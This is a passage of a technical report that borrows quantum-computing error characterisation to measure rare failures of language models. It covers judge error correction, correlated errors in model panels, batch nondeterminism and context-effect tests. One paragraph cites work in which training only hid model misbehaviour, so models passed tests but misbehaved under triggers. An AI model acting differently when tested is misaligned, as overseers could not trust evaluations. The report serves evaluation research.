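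The experiment used 158 circuits and kept about 50 runs of each, roughly a hundredth of the data in a typical experiment on a physical qubit. Even so, some circuits needed at least 1,900 two-qubit gates. The estimated infidelity, a measure of average error, was 0.7% ± 0.4% for one gate, 0.2% ± 0.4% for another and 1.2% ± 1.5% for a third, at 95% confidence. The second and third estimates are consistent with zero error. The misfit was below 2, so there was no significant sign of drift or memory, but an experiment this small would have detected only large effects.

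The team then ran 931 circuits 14,100 times each on an emulator, a detailed simulation of the machine. The larger sample gave a misfit of about 5, yet the wildcard error was less than 1% of the modelled error. The misfit fell to about 1 only when they switched off both leakage and the phase errors that build up while the ions move and cool. Phase errors alone don't violate the assumption that physical gates are fixed, so error correction may have turned them into a memory effect by carrying information from one round to the next.

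Gate set tomography is practical only for small numbers of qubits because the work it requires grows quickly with each added qubit. For n qubits, with d = 2ⁿ, describing one gate takes d²(d² − 1) numbers, and the number of pairings of preparation and measurement sequences grows roughly as d³.

| Qubits | Numbers per gate | Pairings for each repeated germ, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 8 |
| 2 | 240 | 64 |
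| 3 | 4,032 | 512 |
| 10 | 1.1 trillion | 1.1 billion |

Nielsen and colleagues can often remove 50% to 90% of the circuits as redundant. Removing them makes the fit more likely to get stuck, and it doesn't change how quickly the work required grows.

### A language-model judge is an instrument too

When a language model grades another model's outputs, it can miss real failures and flag good answers as failures. The closest counterpart to gate set tomography is estimating these grading errors together with the failure rate. This comparison is the report's own and doesn't come from the papers on model judges.

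Suppose a model's true failure rate is one in 10,000 outputs. The judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 0.1% of good outputs. For a million outputs, we would expect:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Good outputs | 1,000 | 998,900 | 999,900 |
| Total | 1,090 | 998,910 | 1,000,000 |

About 92% of the flags are false, and the share of outputs flagged is 11 times the true failure rate. If we know the judge's error rates, we can correct for them. Let f be the share of all outputs that the judge flags, c the share of failures it catches and a the share of good outputs it wrongly flags. Then f = cθ + a(1 − θ), where θ is the true failure rate, and so

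θ = (f − a)/(c − a)

Here the corrected failure rate is (0.00109 − 0.001)/(0.9 − 0.001), or one in 10,000. Rogan and Gladen published the correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model judges. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the same relation to test whether a failure rate is below a chosen limit. With this judge and a limit of one in 10,000, the flag rate would have to be below 0.109%.

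The correction is fragile when failures are rare, because it subtracts two nearly equal numbers. If we had measured a as 0.09% instead of 0.10%, the estimated failure rate would double. If we had measured it as 0.11%, the estimate would be negative. Lee and colleagues give a formula for the uncertainty, which becomes the following when we count failures instead of correct answers:

variance of θ = [f(1 − f)/n + (1 − θ)² a(1 − a)/m₀ + θ² c(1 − c)/m₁] / (c − a)²

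The judge grades n outputs, and people label m₀ good outputs and m₁ failures to measure the judge's errors. When θ is small, the last term in the brackets almost vanishes, so not knowing c exactly adds little uncertainty. The middle term hardly shrinks. In our example, people would have to label about 12 million good outputs to reduce its contribution to 10% of the failure rate. They could reach the same precision without a judge by labelling about a million outputs.

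Calibration sets are usually much smaller. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of review comments were similar, and calibrated it on 164 pairs. GPT-5.4 wrongly matched 3 of the 94 pairs that were not similar. With a sample that small, the false-match rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 9%. That may be precise enough for measuring common outcomes, but it is useless for measuring a failure rate of one in 10,000.

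Having people read the flagged outputs takes much less work. In our example, they would read 1,090 outputs per million and find 90 failures. They would still have to estimate how many failures the judge missed. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports that judges of transaction agents caught about a fifth of failure patterns. It also points out that, without independent human data, a judge's report of zero failures puts no limit on the true failure rate.

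### Too many false flags in practice

*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem at MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools. In 2.5 million evaluations over six months, the company's judges reported 140,000 failures. A second model failed to confirm 94% of them. On 2,482 synthetic test cases, only 24 of the judges' 4,002 flags were real failures.

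The company chose a suitable judge model for each type of failure and rewrote the instructions so that only clear failures would count. For many types, it also ran the judge several times and raised a flag only if every run found a failure. After these changes, 43 of 88 flags were real failures. This figure isn't fully comparable with the earlier one, because the new instructions also narrowed what counted as a failure. The new judges caught all 570 severe failures that the team had made up to test them, but those were deliberately obvious, so the share of subtle failures they catch is unknown.

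If false flags were independent from run to run, requiring two flags would cut the false-flag rate in our example from one in 1,000 to one in a million. MagicSchool's results show why we can't count on that independence. Its judge for incomplete answers raised a flag only when five runs agreed, and all 20 of its remaining flags were false.

### How much can judges reveal without human labels?

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the joint fit in gate set tomography. They combine a small set of outputs graded by both people and a judge with a much larger set graded only by the judge. They then search for the failure rate, the judge's catch rate and its false-flag rate that make all the grades most probable. To stabilize the fit when human labels are scarce, they keep the judge's two rates within ranges estimated from those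 labels. In their tests, this method cut the mean squared error by up to roughly 9% compared with other methods that treat all outputs alike. Fitting separate rates for different levels of judge confidence cut it by up to roughly 30% compared with the strongest alternative.

This fit still assumes that the human labels are correct, whereas gate set tomography does not assume that any of its preparations or measurements are accurate. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) warns that errors in human labels also distort the judge's calibration. If people wrongly mark one good output in 1,000 as a failure, their labels have the same problem as the judge's in our example.

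Without any trusted labels, the failure rate can be impossible to determine. The flag rate of 0.109% also fits a model that never fails, paired with a judge that wrongly flags 0.109% of its outputs. It fits a model that fails 12 times in 10,000, paired with a judge that catches 90% of failures and raises no false flags. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) proves that if the judges' errors may depend on each other in any way, every failure rate from 0 to 100% remains possible, even with more judges or more prompts.

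As with gauge freedom, different descriptions predict identical data. But here the descriptions disagree about the quantity we want to know, whereas descriptions that differ only by gauge agree on every prediction about the machine's results.

Assumptions about the judges can narrow the range. If their errors are independent once we know whether an output is a failure, three judges are enough to determine the failure rate. Their joint answers give seven independent frequencies for seven unknowns: the failure rate and two error rates per judge. Two judges give only three frequencies for five unknowns. The judges must also be better than chance, because swapping the labels "failure" and "good" would otherwise fit the data equally well. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) makes a similar assumption to estimate error rates from one model's repeated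 judgments.

Independence is hard to defend for models with similar training data. Chen and colleagues drop that assumption and instead use externally supplied limits on the judge's error rates. If we know only that our judge catches at least 90% of failures and wrongly flags at most 0.1% of good outputs, the failure rate must lie between 0.9 and 12 in 10,000. With graded scores or several judges, there may be no failure rate that fits the assumed limits, which shows that the limits are wrong. This check is a counterpart to the misfit test, but it can't reveal wrong limits for a single yes-or-no judge, because some failure rate always fits.

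### When the judge's errors change

The correction formula also assumes that the judge is equally accurate on all the outputs we apply it to. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that testers who reuse one calibration for several models rely on this assumption. The assumption failed at MagicSchool when a vendor's upgrade to the judge model cut the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in a day.

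A judge's error rates can also change while the judge stays the same. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an analysis of web agents in which one judge recognised 84% of successes in the shortest runs and 18% in the longest. If one agent tends to produce longer runs than another, the same two error rates can't be accurate for both. In a partly simulated comparison of four agents, the standard correction was off by up to 24.5 percentage points and never ranked all four correctly in 250 attempts.

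Their preferred remedy is a random human audit. A statistical model predicts whether each run succeeded, people label a random sample of runs, and the analyst uses the model's errors on that sample to correct the average. If each run has a known chance of selection, the estimate is right on average even when the predictions are poor. In the same comparison, the largest bias fell below 0.3 percentage points.

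Rare failures would make such an audit much noisier. Suppose people read every flagged output in our example and a random 1% of the rest, which comes to almost 10,000 unflagged outputs. They would have only about a 10% chance of finding any of the ten failures that the judge missed. If they did find one, it would count as 100 failures and roughly double the estimate.

Ameur and colleagues also use a method similar to wildcard error. They let the answers of three judges depart from independence by up to a set amount and report every success rate that still fits the data. In one simulated example, assuming independence gave a success rate of 50.2% when the true rate was 52.5%, and allowing for the full dependence gave a range from 41.3% to 59.7%. The size of the wildcard error is set by the misfit between the model and the data, but the size of this allowance has to come from outside the data,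 such as from human labels, because three judges provide only as many frequencies as there are unknowns and so can't reveal a misfit.

### No complete description of a network

Blume-Kohout and colleagues (2013) call a gate set "a complete description of a black box". For the logical qubit on the Quantinuum processor, 43 measurable numbers describe the preparation, the measurement and four gates. As long as the misfit stays small, these numbers can be used to predict the result of any sequence of those gates, including sequences nobody has run.

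We know of no similar list of measured numbers for a language model. Its weights determine the probability of every answer, but there are often billions of them, and we generally have to run the model on a particular prompt to find out what they imply for it. We can use the failure rate and the judge's two error rates to predict how many flags there will be in another sample of the same kind, but not which prompt will cause the next failure or how often the model will fail on prompts unlike those in the sample.

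## How are errors that strike together found, and why do they defeat redundancy?

If a part fails too often, engineers can install several and take a majority vote. This can make a very reliable system out of mediocre parts, but only if the parts rarely fail together. Joint failures are hard to find in short tests, because a disturbance that comes once an hour won't occur during most of them. Physicists at Google found such disturbances by correcting ordinary errors so well that the disturbances caused most of the errors that remained.

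### How a code should suppress errors

The simplest error-correcting code, the repetition code, stores several copies of one bit. The number of copies, d, is the code's distance. If 0 is stored as 00000 and noise flips two of the copies, the majority is still 0. Because reading a qubit disturbs it, a quantum computer uses extra qubits to check whether neighbouring copies agree. A program called a decoder works out from the disagreements which qubits most likely flipped.

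The code fails only if at least (d + 1)/2 copies flip before the decoder can correct them. Adding two copies means that one more error has to happen at the same time, so it should divide the failure rate by a constant factor. The trial here is one cycle, or round of checks, and the failure rate per cycle is roughly proportional to

(p/p_thr)^((d + 1)/2)

where p is the error rate of the physical qubits and p_thr is a threshold that depends on the code. Below the threshold, the failure rate falls exponentially as the code grows. Above it, extra qubits add errors faster than the code can remove them.

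This assumes that errors are local and independent. Tan, Pattison and colleagues (2024), in *Resilience of the surface code to error bursts*, allow for occasional bursts that affect the whole code, and split the failure rate into two parts:

q_burst/τ + (1 − 1/τ) q_background

Here τ is the average number of cycles between bursts, and q_burst and q_background are the chances of failure in a cycle with and without a burst. A larger code can make q_background tiny. But if a burst leaves the stored bit completely random, q_burst is 1/2, and the failure rate can't fall below 1/(2τ) however large the code is.

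### Two floors at Google

A practical quantum computer needs a code that corrects both bit flips, which swap 0 and 1, and phase errors. The leading candidate, the surface code, takes 2d² − 1 qubits at distance d. *Suppressing quantum errors by scaling a surface code logical qubit* (Google Quantum AI, 2022) reported a failure rate of 2.9% per cycle for a distance-5 surface code, which is far too high for rare failures to show up. A repetition code corrects only one of the two kinds of error, so it is no use for quantum calculations, but it reaches much lower failure rates with the same qubits.

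The team ran a distance-25 repetition code for 50 cycles, 500,000 times, and used subsets of the data from each run to test how smaller codes would have done. The failure rate levelled off at about 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ per cycle as the code size increased. Many of the failures came at a moment when the number of disagreements spiked across the chip, which the team attributed to a high-energy impact, such as a cosmic ray. Without the 0.15% of runs around that moment, the failure rate was 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ per cycle. These rates correspond to about 42 failed runs in the full data and 4 after those runs are excluded. Because a single event caused most of the 42 failures, they were little help in estimating how often such events occur.

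An impact breaks up pairs of electrons in the superconducting metal of the qubits. The fragments, called quasiparticles, can tunnel through a junction in a qubit and absorb the qubit's energy. For its next processors, Google redesigned the junctions to form a barrier against quasiparticles, a technique called gap engineering. Google Quantum AI and Collaborators (2024) then ran a distance-29 repetition code for 20 billion cycles over 5.5 hours, as reported in *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold*.

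Between distances 5 and 11, each increase of two in distance cut the failure rate by a factor of 8.4. If this had continued to distance 29, the rate would have fallen by a further factor of 200 million. Instead, it fell more slowly above distance 15 and approached a new floor near 10⁻¹⁰. The team saw no failures at distance 29, but thought this was probably luck in decoding the worst bursts.

They then looked at when and where the checks found disagreements around each failure, and saw two patterns. In the milder one, disagreements at one or two checks more than tripled and then settled over tens or hundreds of cycles. In the other, a burst affected many checks at once in a neighbourhood of about 30 qubits and died away over about 400 microseconds. Six of these large bursts occurred in the whole experiment, or about one every 3 billion cycles. If τ is 3 billion cycles, 1/(2τ) is 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰,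 close to the observed floor.

Correlated errors can matter more than their frequency suggests. In the same paper, the team tested a way of removing leakage, in which a qubit leaves the states 0 and 1 and can cause errors in its neighbours. The method reduced the number of disagreements in a distance-5 surface code by only 12%, but the factor by which a larger code suppresses failures rose 35%.

### Tracing the bursts to their cause

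The error-correction data showed that bursts happened but revealed little about why. In *Correlated Error Bursts in a Gap-Engineered Superconducting Qubit Array*, Kurilovich, Roberts and colleagues (2025) stopped correcting errors and monitored 60 qubits directly. Every 5 microseconds, they measured each qubit's energy loss and its phase errors, measuring the phase errors both with and without an echo pulse. The pulse comes halfway through the wait and cancels the effect of a steady shift in the qubit's frequency.

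Only 18 bursts were immediately obvious in two hours of data. To find weaker ones, the researchers added up the errors on all qubits and searched the total for a sudden jump followed by a decline over about 1.5 milliseconds. This raised the count to 101, or one every 71 seconds. With a slightly lower detection threshold, more than 15% of detections would have been false, compared with about 2% or less at the threshold they chose. They caution that they could have missed small bursts that were much shorter or longer.

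The phase errors lasted about a millisecond, but the echo pulse removed nearly all of them after the first 10 microseconds. This meant the impacts had temporarily shifted the qubits' frequencies, by up to 3 MHz. The barrier still kept most quasiparticles from tunnelling, but their presence near the junction was enough to change the frequency.

Two further experiments connected these shifts to error correction. In the first, the researchers ran a repetition code next to monitored qubits for eight hours and found 105 bursts. Phase errors on the monitored qubits generally coincided with disagreements in the code. In the second, they deliberately shifted the frequencies by 1 MHz, which raised the probability of a disagreement by 17% in the original circuit and by 2% in one with better-placed echo pulses. Bursts from real impacts lasted only about 10 microseconds in the improved circuit. Kurilovich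 and colleagues call the phase errors a "plausible explanation" for the floor at 10⁻¹⁰.

Short bursts may be tolerable. Tan and colleagues simulated a surface code with a background error rate of 0.1% and one burst a minute, and aimed for one failure in a trillion cycles. When bursts raised the error rate 15-fold, the code needed less than twice as many qubits as it would without bursts, but the number needed rose quickly for stronger bursts. Each simulated burst lasted only one round of checks, whereas the shortened bursts at Google still lasted about ten.

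### Five voters with a shared cause of failure

A small example shows how little correlation it takes to defeat a vote. Suppose five voters answer yes-or-no questions and each is wrong 1% of the time. If they fail independently, the chance that at least three are wrong on the same question is

10 × 0.01³ × 0.99² + 5 × 0.01⁴ × 0.99 + 0.01⁵ ≈ 0.00001

or about one in 100,000. Now suppose that a tenth of each voter's failures come from a cause that affects all five together. On 0.1% of questions, the vote is then unanimous and wrong. The majority fails about once in 1,000 questions, 100 times as often as before, even though each voter is still right 99% of the time.

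| Voters | Wrong majority, independent failures | Wrong majority, a tenth of failures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 1 in 3,400 | 1 in 800 |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 990 |
| 7 | 1 in 2.9 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| 9 | 1 in 82 million | 1 in 1,000 |

The last column levels off, as Google's curves do. The correlation between any two voters' errors is only about 0.1, which a tester could easily dismiss as harmless.

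### Programs written separately

N-version programming borrows majority voting from hardware and applies it to programs that separate teams write to the same specification. The technique depends on the teams making different mistakes. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested this with 27 students at two universities. Each student, without discussing the work with the others, wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Every program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment.

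Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But several programs failed on the same input much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, and on some inputs eight failed. The students gave very similar answers when asked which parts of the problem had been hardest.

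*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. Combining 23 models with three programming languages produced 69 programs, and 48 of them passed the initial tests. At least two programs failed on 429 of the million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently.

Many of these failures came from one geometry mistake. The programs had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, but many calculated the circle that passes through all three. If the points lie almost in a straight line, that circle is enormous, although a circle only as wide as the distance between the outer two would contain them. The mistake appeared in programs written in different languages and by different companies' agents.

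Voting still helped, because it removed unusual mistakes. Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 possible groups of three programs, and the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. The worst group failed on 419 inputs, compared with 10,469 for the worst program. The number 419 recurs in their results, apparently because a cluster of programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Any group with two members of that cluster fails on all of those inputs, so voting doesn't remove the mistake they share.

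### Different models, same wrong answers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. Choosing the most accurate models for a panel may therefore make it less diverse.

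Some of this agreement probably comes from the questions, because one wrong option is often more tempting than the others, but it still hurts a majority vote. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but a vote among them was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

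Panels of judges have the same weakness. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The right answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen. The panel scored 72.0% and its best member 71.8%, while a simulated panel of independent judges with the same individual accuracy scored about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. People often disagree about these items, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings. Even so, a panel whose members share the same reading provides little more information than a single judge.

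Kohli summarises the loss as an effective number of independent votes:

k/(1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. With φ = 0.391, nine judges are worth 2.2 independent ones. By the same formula, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that ten judges with an average correlation of 0.21 were worth about 3.5.

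These numbers can make rare failures look less likely than they are. For the five voters in the example above, the formula gives 3.6 effective votes. According to the table, a panel of that size with independent errors would fail between once in 3,400 and once in 100,000 questions, but the five voters actually fail once in 990. An average correlation doesn't distinguish many small overlaps from one cause that affects every voter.

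### Adding voters until accuracy stops improving

Kohli's study resembles the repetition-code experiment, although the comparison with quantum codes is this report's own. Kohli calculated the effective number of votes for every subset of the nine judges. Subsets of five averaged 1.96 effective votes, and including the other four judges added only 0.22. At the measured correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth no more than about 2.6 votes.

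*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measures how often every model in a much larger pool fails on the same question. This rate limits the accuracy of any method that picks one of the models' answers, including a vote. On 330 competition mathematics problems, all 67 models were wrong on 17, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the average correlation between pairs predicted 2.1%. In smaller groups drawn from the pool, the prediction was right for pairs and became steadily worse as the groups grew. Chen also proves that for three or more models, pairwise correlations can't determine how often all of them fail.

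With only 17 such problems, the true rate could be from 3% to 8%. Some of the 17 may instead reflect faults in the answer key or the grading program, which would look the same as a failure shared by all models. An earlier version of Chen's grader misjudged one model's accuracy by 26 percentage points.

Chen found no multiple-choice science question that every model got wrong, perhaps because in a large pool some model will guess correctly. But when the models had to write their own answers to 79 of these questions, they all failed the same 10.

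So researchers have tried adding models, but extra models soon stop helping. Google's codes improved exponentially over several sizes before reaching a floor near one failure in 10 billion cycles. Panels of models show no comparable stretch of improvement, and Chen measured a floor of around one in 20. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that, in a standard model of dependence where all pairs of models have the same positive correlation, even the best way of combining their answers leaves an error floor above zero, however many models are added.

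Panels can do poorly because of unequal accuracy as well as correlation, since two weaker models can outvote a stronger one. Chen tested every group of three from a pool of 15 models, and on hard questions the majority was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the group's best member, partly for this reason. When the models were about equally accurate, mixing three of them beat sampling the best one three times by an average of 2.7 points.

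Voting over repeated samples from one model corrects only errors caused by the randomness of sampling. If a query has an elicitation probability of 10%, a majority vote over five samples fails 0.9% of the time. If the elicitation probability is 60%, the vote fails 68% of the time, which is more often than a single sample does.

We know of no study that has added voters to see whether the rate of a rare failure stops falling. By the rule of three, a 95% chance of seeing a shared failure that affects one query in 10,000 requires about 30,000 queries, each with a trustworthy answer to compare against.

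The trustworthy answers are essential because shared mistakes in models are harder to notice than bursts in qubits. A burst flips some qubits and not others, so the code's own checks show many disagreements. Models that share a misconception agree with one another, so comparing their answers doesn't reveal the mistake. When Kohli's nine judges were unanimous, they were still wrong 9% of the time.

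Once testers have the right answers, they can look for kinds of input where errors cluster, much as Google looked for errors that clustered in time and place on a chip. The agents' programs failed together on a particular question about circles. In 51% of the mistakes that all nine judges shared in Kohli's study, the judges saw a contradiction where most people saw none. A tester who knows about such a cluster can write more queries of the same kind and measure the shared failure without waiting for it to turn up in a random sample.

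## How is crosstalk detected, and what is its counterpart in a language model?

The bursts at Google came from outside the qubits, but qubits also disturb one another. A microwave pulse intended for one qubit can leak to the one beside it and turn the neighbour slightly too. Engineers call this crosstalk, a word from telephony, where a caller could sometimes hear a conversation on another line.

### What a processor without crosstalk would do

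The physical causes of crosstalk differ from machine to machine, so Sarovar, Proctor and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting crosstalk errors in quantum information processors*, define it by its effects. A processor is free of crosstalk if it meets two conditions:

- **Locality:** a circuit creates no correlation between qubits unless it contains a gate that should couple them.
- **Independence:** the effect of a gate on its own qubits doesn't depend on which gates run elsewhere at the same time.

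A leaking pulse violates independence. A fluctuating magnetic field that turns two qubits together violates locality, even though neither qubit affects the other.

The paper also gives an equivalent definition that needs no model of the gates. Divide the processor into regions that should not interact. Let Sᵢ be the settings for region i, which are usually the gates the tester chooses to run there, and let Rᵢ be the measured results. The region is free of crosstalk if

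P(Rᵢ | Sᵢ, T) = P(Rᵢ | Sᵢ)

where T is any set of settings and results from other regions. Once we know what ran on a region, information about the rest of the machine should not help us predict its results.

Suppose qubit B gives a wrong result in 300 of 10,000 runs while qubit A is idle, and in 500 of 10,000 while A is busy. If A made no difference, we would expect about 400 errors in each case. The test statistic adds up a term for each possible outcome:

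G² = 2 Σ n ln(n/e)

where n is the observed count and e the expected one. Here G² is about 53. Chance alone would push it above 6.6 only 1% of the time, so B's results almost certainly depend on A's settings.

### Drawing a graph of influences

Nobody can test every combination of settings. If each of 50 qubits can either idle or flip, there are about 10¹⁵ combinations for a single time step, and a machine could in principle fail on only one of them. Sarovar and colleagues therefore look for crosstalk that involves just a few regions at once:

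1. For each region, draw 10 to 30 random gate sequences of the same length.
2. Run each sequence alongside several random choices of sequences for the other regions. Include some idle sequences, because an idle qubit often has the least noise of its own and shows disturbances most clearly.
3. Repeat every combination at least 1,000 times, in mixed order so that drift doesn't look like crosstalk.
4. Draw a graph that links the settings and results of all regions, and remove each link for which a statistical test finds no dependence, including tests that hold other variables fixed.
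5. Read any remaining link between different regions as a sign of crosstalk.

With six regions, ten sequences per region and five contexts for each sequence, this takes 300 circuits. Running every combination of sequences would take a million.

The team tried the method only in simulation. In one two-qubit example, a certain gate on the first qubit scrambled the second with a probability of 1%, about the same as each qubit's ordinary error per gate. After 100 circuits of 30 gates, each repeated 10,000 times, the graph correctly linked the first qubit's settings to the second qubit's results. The team repeated each circuit 100,000 times to find a slight unwanted coupling between the qubits, and did the same to find a readout error on one qubit that depended on the other.

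The six-qubit example had two rows of three, and gates on the bottom row disturbed the qubits directly above. The method found these vertical pairs by running 300 circuits 10,000 times each, for a total of three million runs. That is a lot of data for disturbances of 1% per gate, so the method reduces the number of combinations of settings to test, but not the number of trials needed to detect a rare failure.

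The algorithm can also miss an effect that depends on several regions jointly. If a result changes only when exactly one of two other regions is active, the result can look independent of each region separately, so the algorithm removes both links. Sarovar and colleagues consider such cases artificial for real processors.

### How much crosstalk is there, and of what kind?

The graph shows where crosstalk occurs but is a poor guide to its size. Simultaneous randomized benchmarking measures the size directly. Gambetta, Córcoles and colleagues (2012), in *Characterization of addressability by simultaneous randomized benchmarking*, benchmarked each of two qubits while the other was idle, and then both at once. They did this on two devices with the same layout:

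| | Error per gate, other qubit idle | Error per gate, both active |
|---|---|---|
| Device A, qubit 1 | 0.39% | 0.86% |
| Device A, qubit 2 | 0.67% | 1.20% |
| Device B, qubit 1 | 0.29% | 0.32% |
| Device B, qubit 2 | 0.37% | 0.43% |

On device A, the qubits' frequencies were 66 MHz apart, so a pulse meant for one qubit was close to the other's frequency. On device B, they were 579 MHz apart, and the increases were too small to distinguish from zero.

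The third experiment also shows whether errors affect both qubits together. If the errors are independent, the decay parameter for the correlation between the two results equals the product of the decay parameters for the separate qubits. On device A, these values differed by 0.005 ± 0.0018, which suggests correlated errors. *High-fidelity iSWAP gate with Double Transmon Coupler* (2026) uses the same check and reports that the two values matched within the margin of error, as expected for qubits that a new coupler has isolated from each other.

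To repair crosstalk, engineers also need to know what kind it is. *Experimental Characterization of Crosstalk Errors with Simultaneous Gate Set Tomography* fits three models to the same data from a pair of qubits. The smallest has 86 parameters and allows no crosstalk. The next has about 230 and lets each gate's effect depend on what is being done to the other qubit. The largest has about 1,700 and also allows gates on separate qubits to create correlations between the qubits.

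On a superconducting processor, one qubit's error rate rose from 0.082% to 0.13% when its neighbour was active, while the neighbour's stayed near 0.07% either way. The 230-number model explained the tomography data about as well as the largest model, so there was no sign that the gates were creating correlations. The model without crosstalk needed a wildcard error of 0.85%, compared with 0.15% for the 230-number model. The engineers then added a pulse that cancelled the leak, which lowered the affected qubit's error rate to 0.100%.

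In a pair of trapped ions, one ion had a lower error rate when its neighbour was active (about 0.6%) than when its neighbour was idle (about 0.9%). The uncertainties are large, but tomography supported the explanation that the gates were most accurate when both ions ran the same gate at once, because the engineers had calibrated them that way. An idle neighbour therefore doesn't always give the lowest error rate.

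These methods become expensive on large machines. Hawley and Shyu (2026), in *CrossBench*, sort the qubits of a whole processor into "drivers", which repeat one gate, and "spectators", which run another and are then measured. These are the average spectator error rates on IBM's 156-qubit Kingston processor:

| Gate on spectator | Driver idle | Driver SX | Driver X | Driver CZ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
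| Idle | 7.6% | 9.4% | 10.5% | 10.2% |
| SX | 9.2% | 10.4% | 11.7% | 10.2% |
| X | 16.4% | 16.9% | 18.7% | 16.2% |
| CZ | 29.4% | 31.0% | 29.2% | 31.9% |

X flips a qubit, SX does half a flip, and CZ acts on two qubits. Only rates in the same row can be meaningfully compared, because each rate also includes readout errors and the spectator's own gate errors. Idle spectators had significantly higher error rates next to drivers running X than next to idle drivers. Some of the weaker differences may be due to chance. Comparing every pair of drivers on the study's three processors would take 72 tests, and about three or four would give p-values below the usual 5% threshold even without crosstalk.

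### Answers that depend on other people's requests

We can apply the same definition to a language model by checking whether its results depend on something that should be irrelevant. The comparisons from here on are this report's own.

The closest counterpart to crosstalk arises when a company's servers process requests from many users together in a batch. One user's answer should not depend on the other users' requests, but *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that it often does. Horace He and colleagues published it in September 2025 on *Connectionism*, the research blog of the AI company Thinking Machines.

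The cause is rounding. A computer that keeps three significant digits and adds 4 to 1,000 gets 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,010. Real hardware keeps more digits, but the order of addition still affects the result slightly, and common software changes the order depending on the batch size. When two candidate tokens have almost the same probability, this difference can change which one ranks higher, and the model then continues the answer from different text.

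At temperature zero, a setting at which the software always picks the most probable token, He and colleagues sent the same request 1,000 times. They got 80 different answers, according to *Batch-Invariant Kernels*, a later explanation of the work. All 1,000 responses were identical up to token 103, where 992 continued one way and 8 another.

At temperature zero, the elicitation probability of a fixed query should be either 0 or 1, but batch effects can put it in between. If the 8 unusual answers had each contained a failure, the elicitation probability would have been 0.8%, and a tester using an otherwise idle server might never have seen one. Software can prevent this by adding numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. According to the developer Simon Willison's blog entry *11th September 2025* (2025), the team ran the small model Qwen3-8B deterministically in this way.

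Users of a shared quantum processor have a similar problem, because they can't see when other users will run disruptive gates. Kang, Harper and colleagues (2025), in *Time-adaptive single-shot crosstalk detector on superconducting quantum computer*, propose setting aside some qubits as sensors. In simulations based on noise from an IBM machine, the sensors detected disturbances with an average success rate of 85% or 93%, depending on how the noise was scaled. The operator of a language model could add a sensor query to each batch, chosen so that the two most likely next tokens are nearly tied, and check whether its answer changes. A change would show that the batch had affected the arithmetic, but not that anyone else's answer was wrong. Serving faults that come and go over time need other tests.

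### A factorial test for irrelevant text

Text elsewhere in a conversation can also change how a model handles the current request. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which some attempts to remove misbehaviour by further training only hid it, so the models passed standard tests but still misbehaved when the context contained certain triggers.

The driver and spectator tables suggest looking for such effects with a simple factorial test, which combines every level of one factor with every level of another. The rows could be four tasks: a word problem, a factual question, a dangerous request, and a request for someone's private data. The columns could be four unrelated passages of equal length placed before the task: neutral filler, computer code, a short story, and an angry exchange. The tester defines a failure for each task in advance,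 uses the same queries in every column, starts a new session each time and runs everything in random order.

The filler corresponds to the idle driver. Leaving the space empty would be a worse baseline, because context length might itself affect the answer. The tester should look for changes in both directions, since the quiet condition wasn't always the best one for the trapped ions.

Comparing each of the other three passages with the filler gives 12 comparisons. If these were independent, using the usual 5% threshold for each would give a 46% chance of at least one false alarm, so each needs a stricter threshold of about 0.4%. Detecting a rise in the failure rate from 1% to 2% with 80% probability then takes about 4,000 queries per cell, or 65,000 in all. Detecting a rise from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000 takes about 6.6 million queries in all.

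The tester can also combine passages to catch the joint effects that the graph method misses. Suppose a model fails 10% of the time when exactly one of two phrases is present, and never when both or neither are. Averaged over the presence and absence of the other phrase, each phrase seems to have no effect. The interaction reveals it:

p(both) − p(first only) − p(second only) + p(neither) = −20 percentage points

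### Training on one task and changing another

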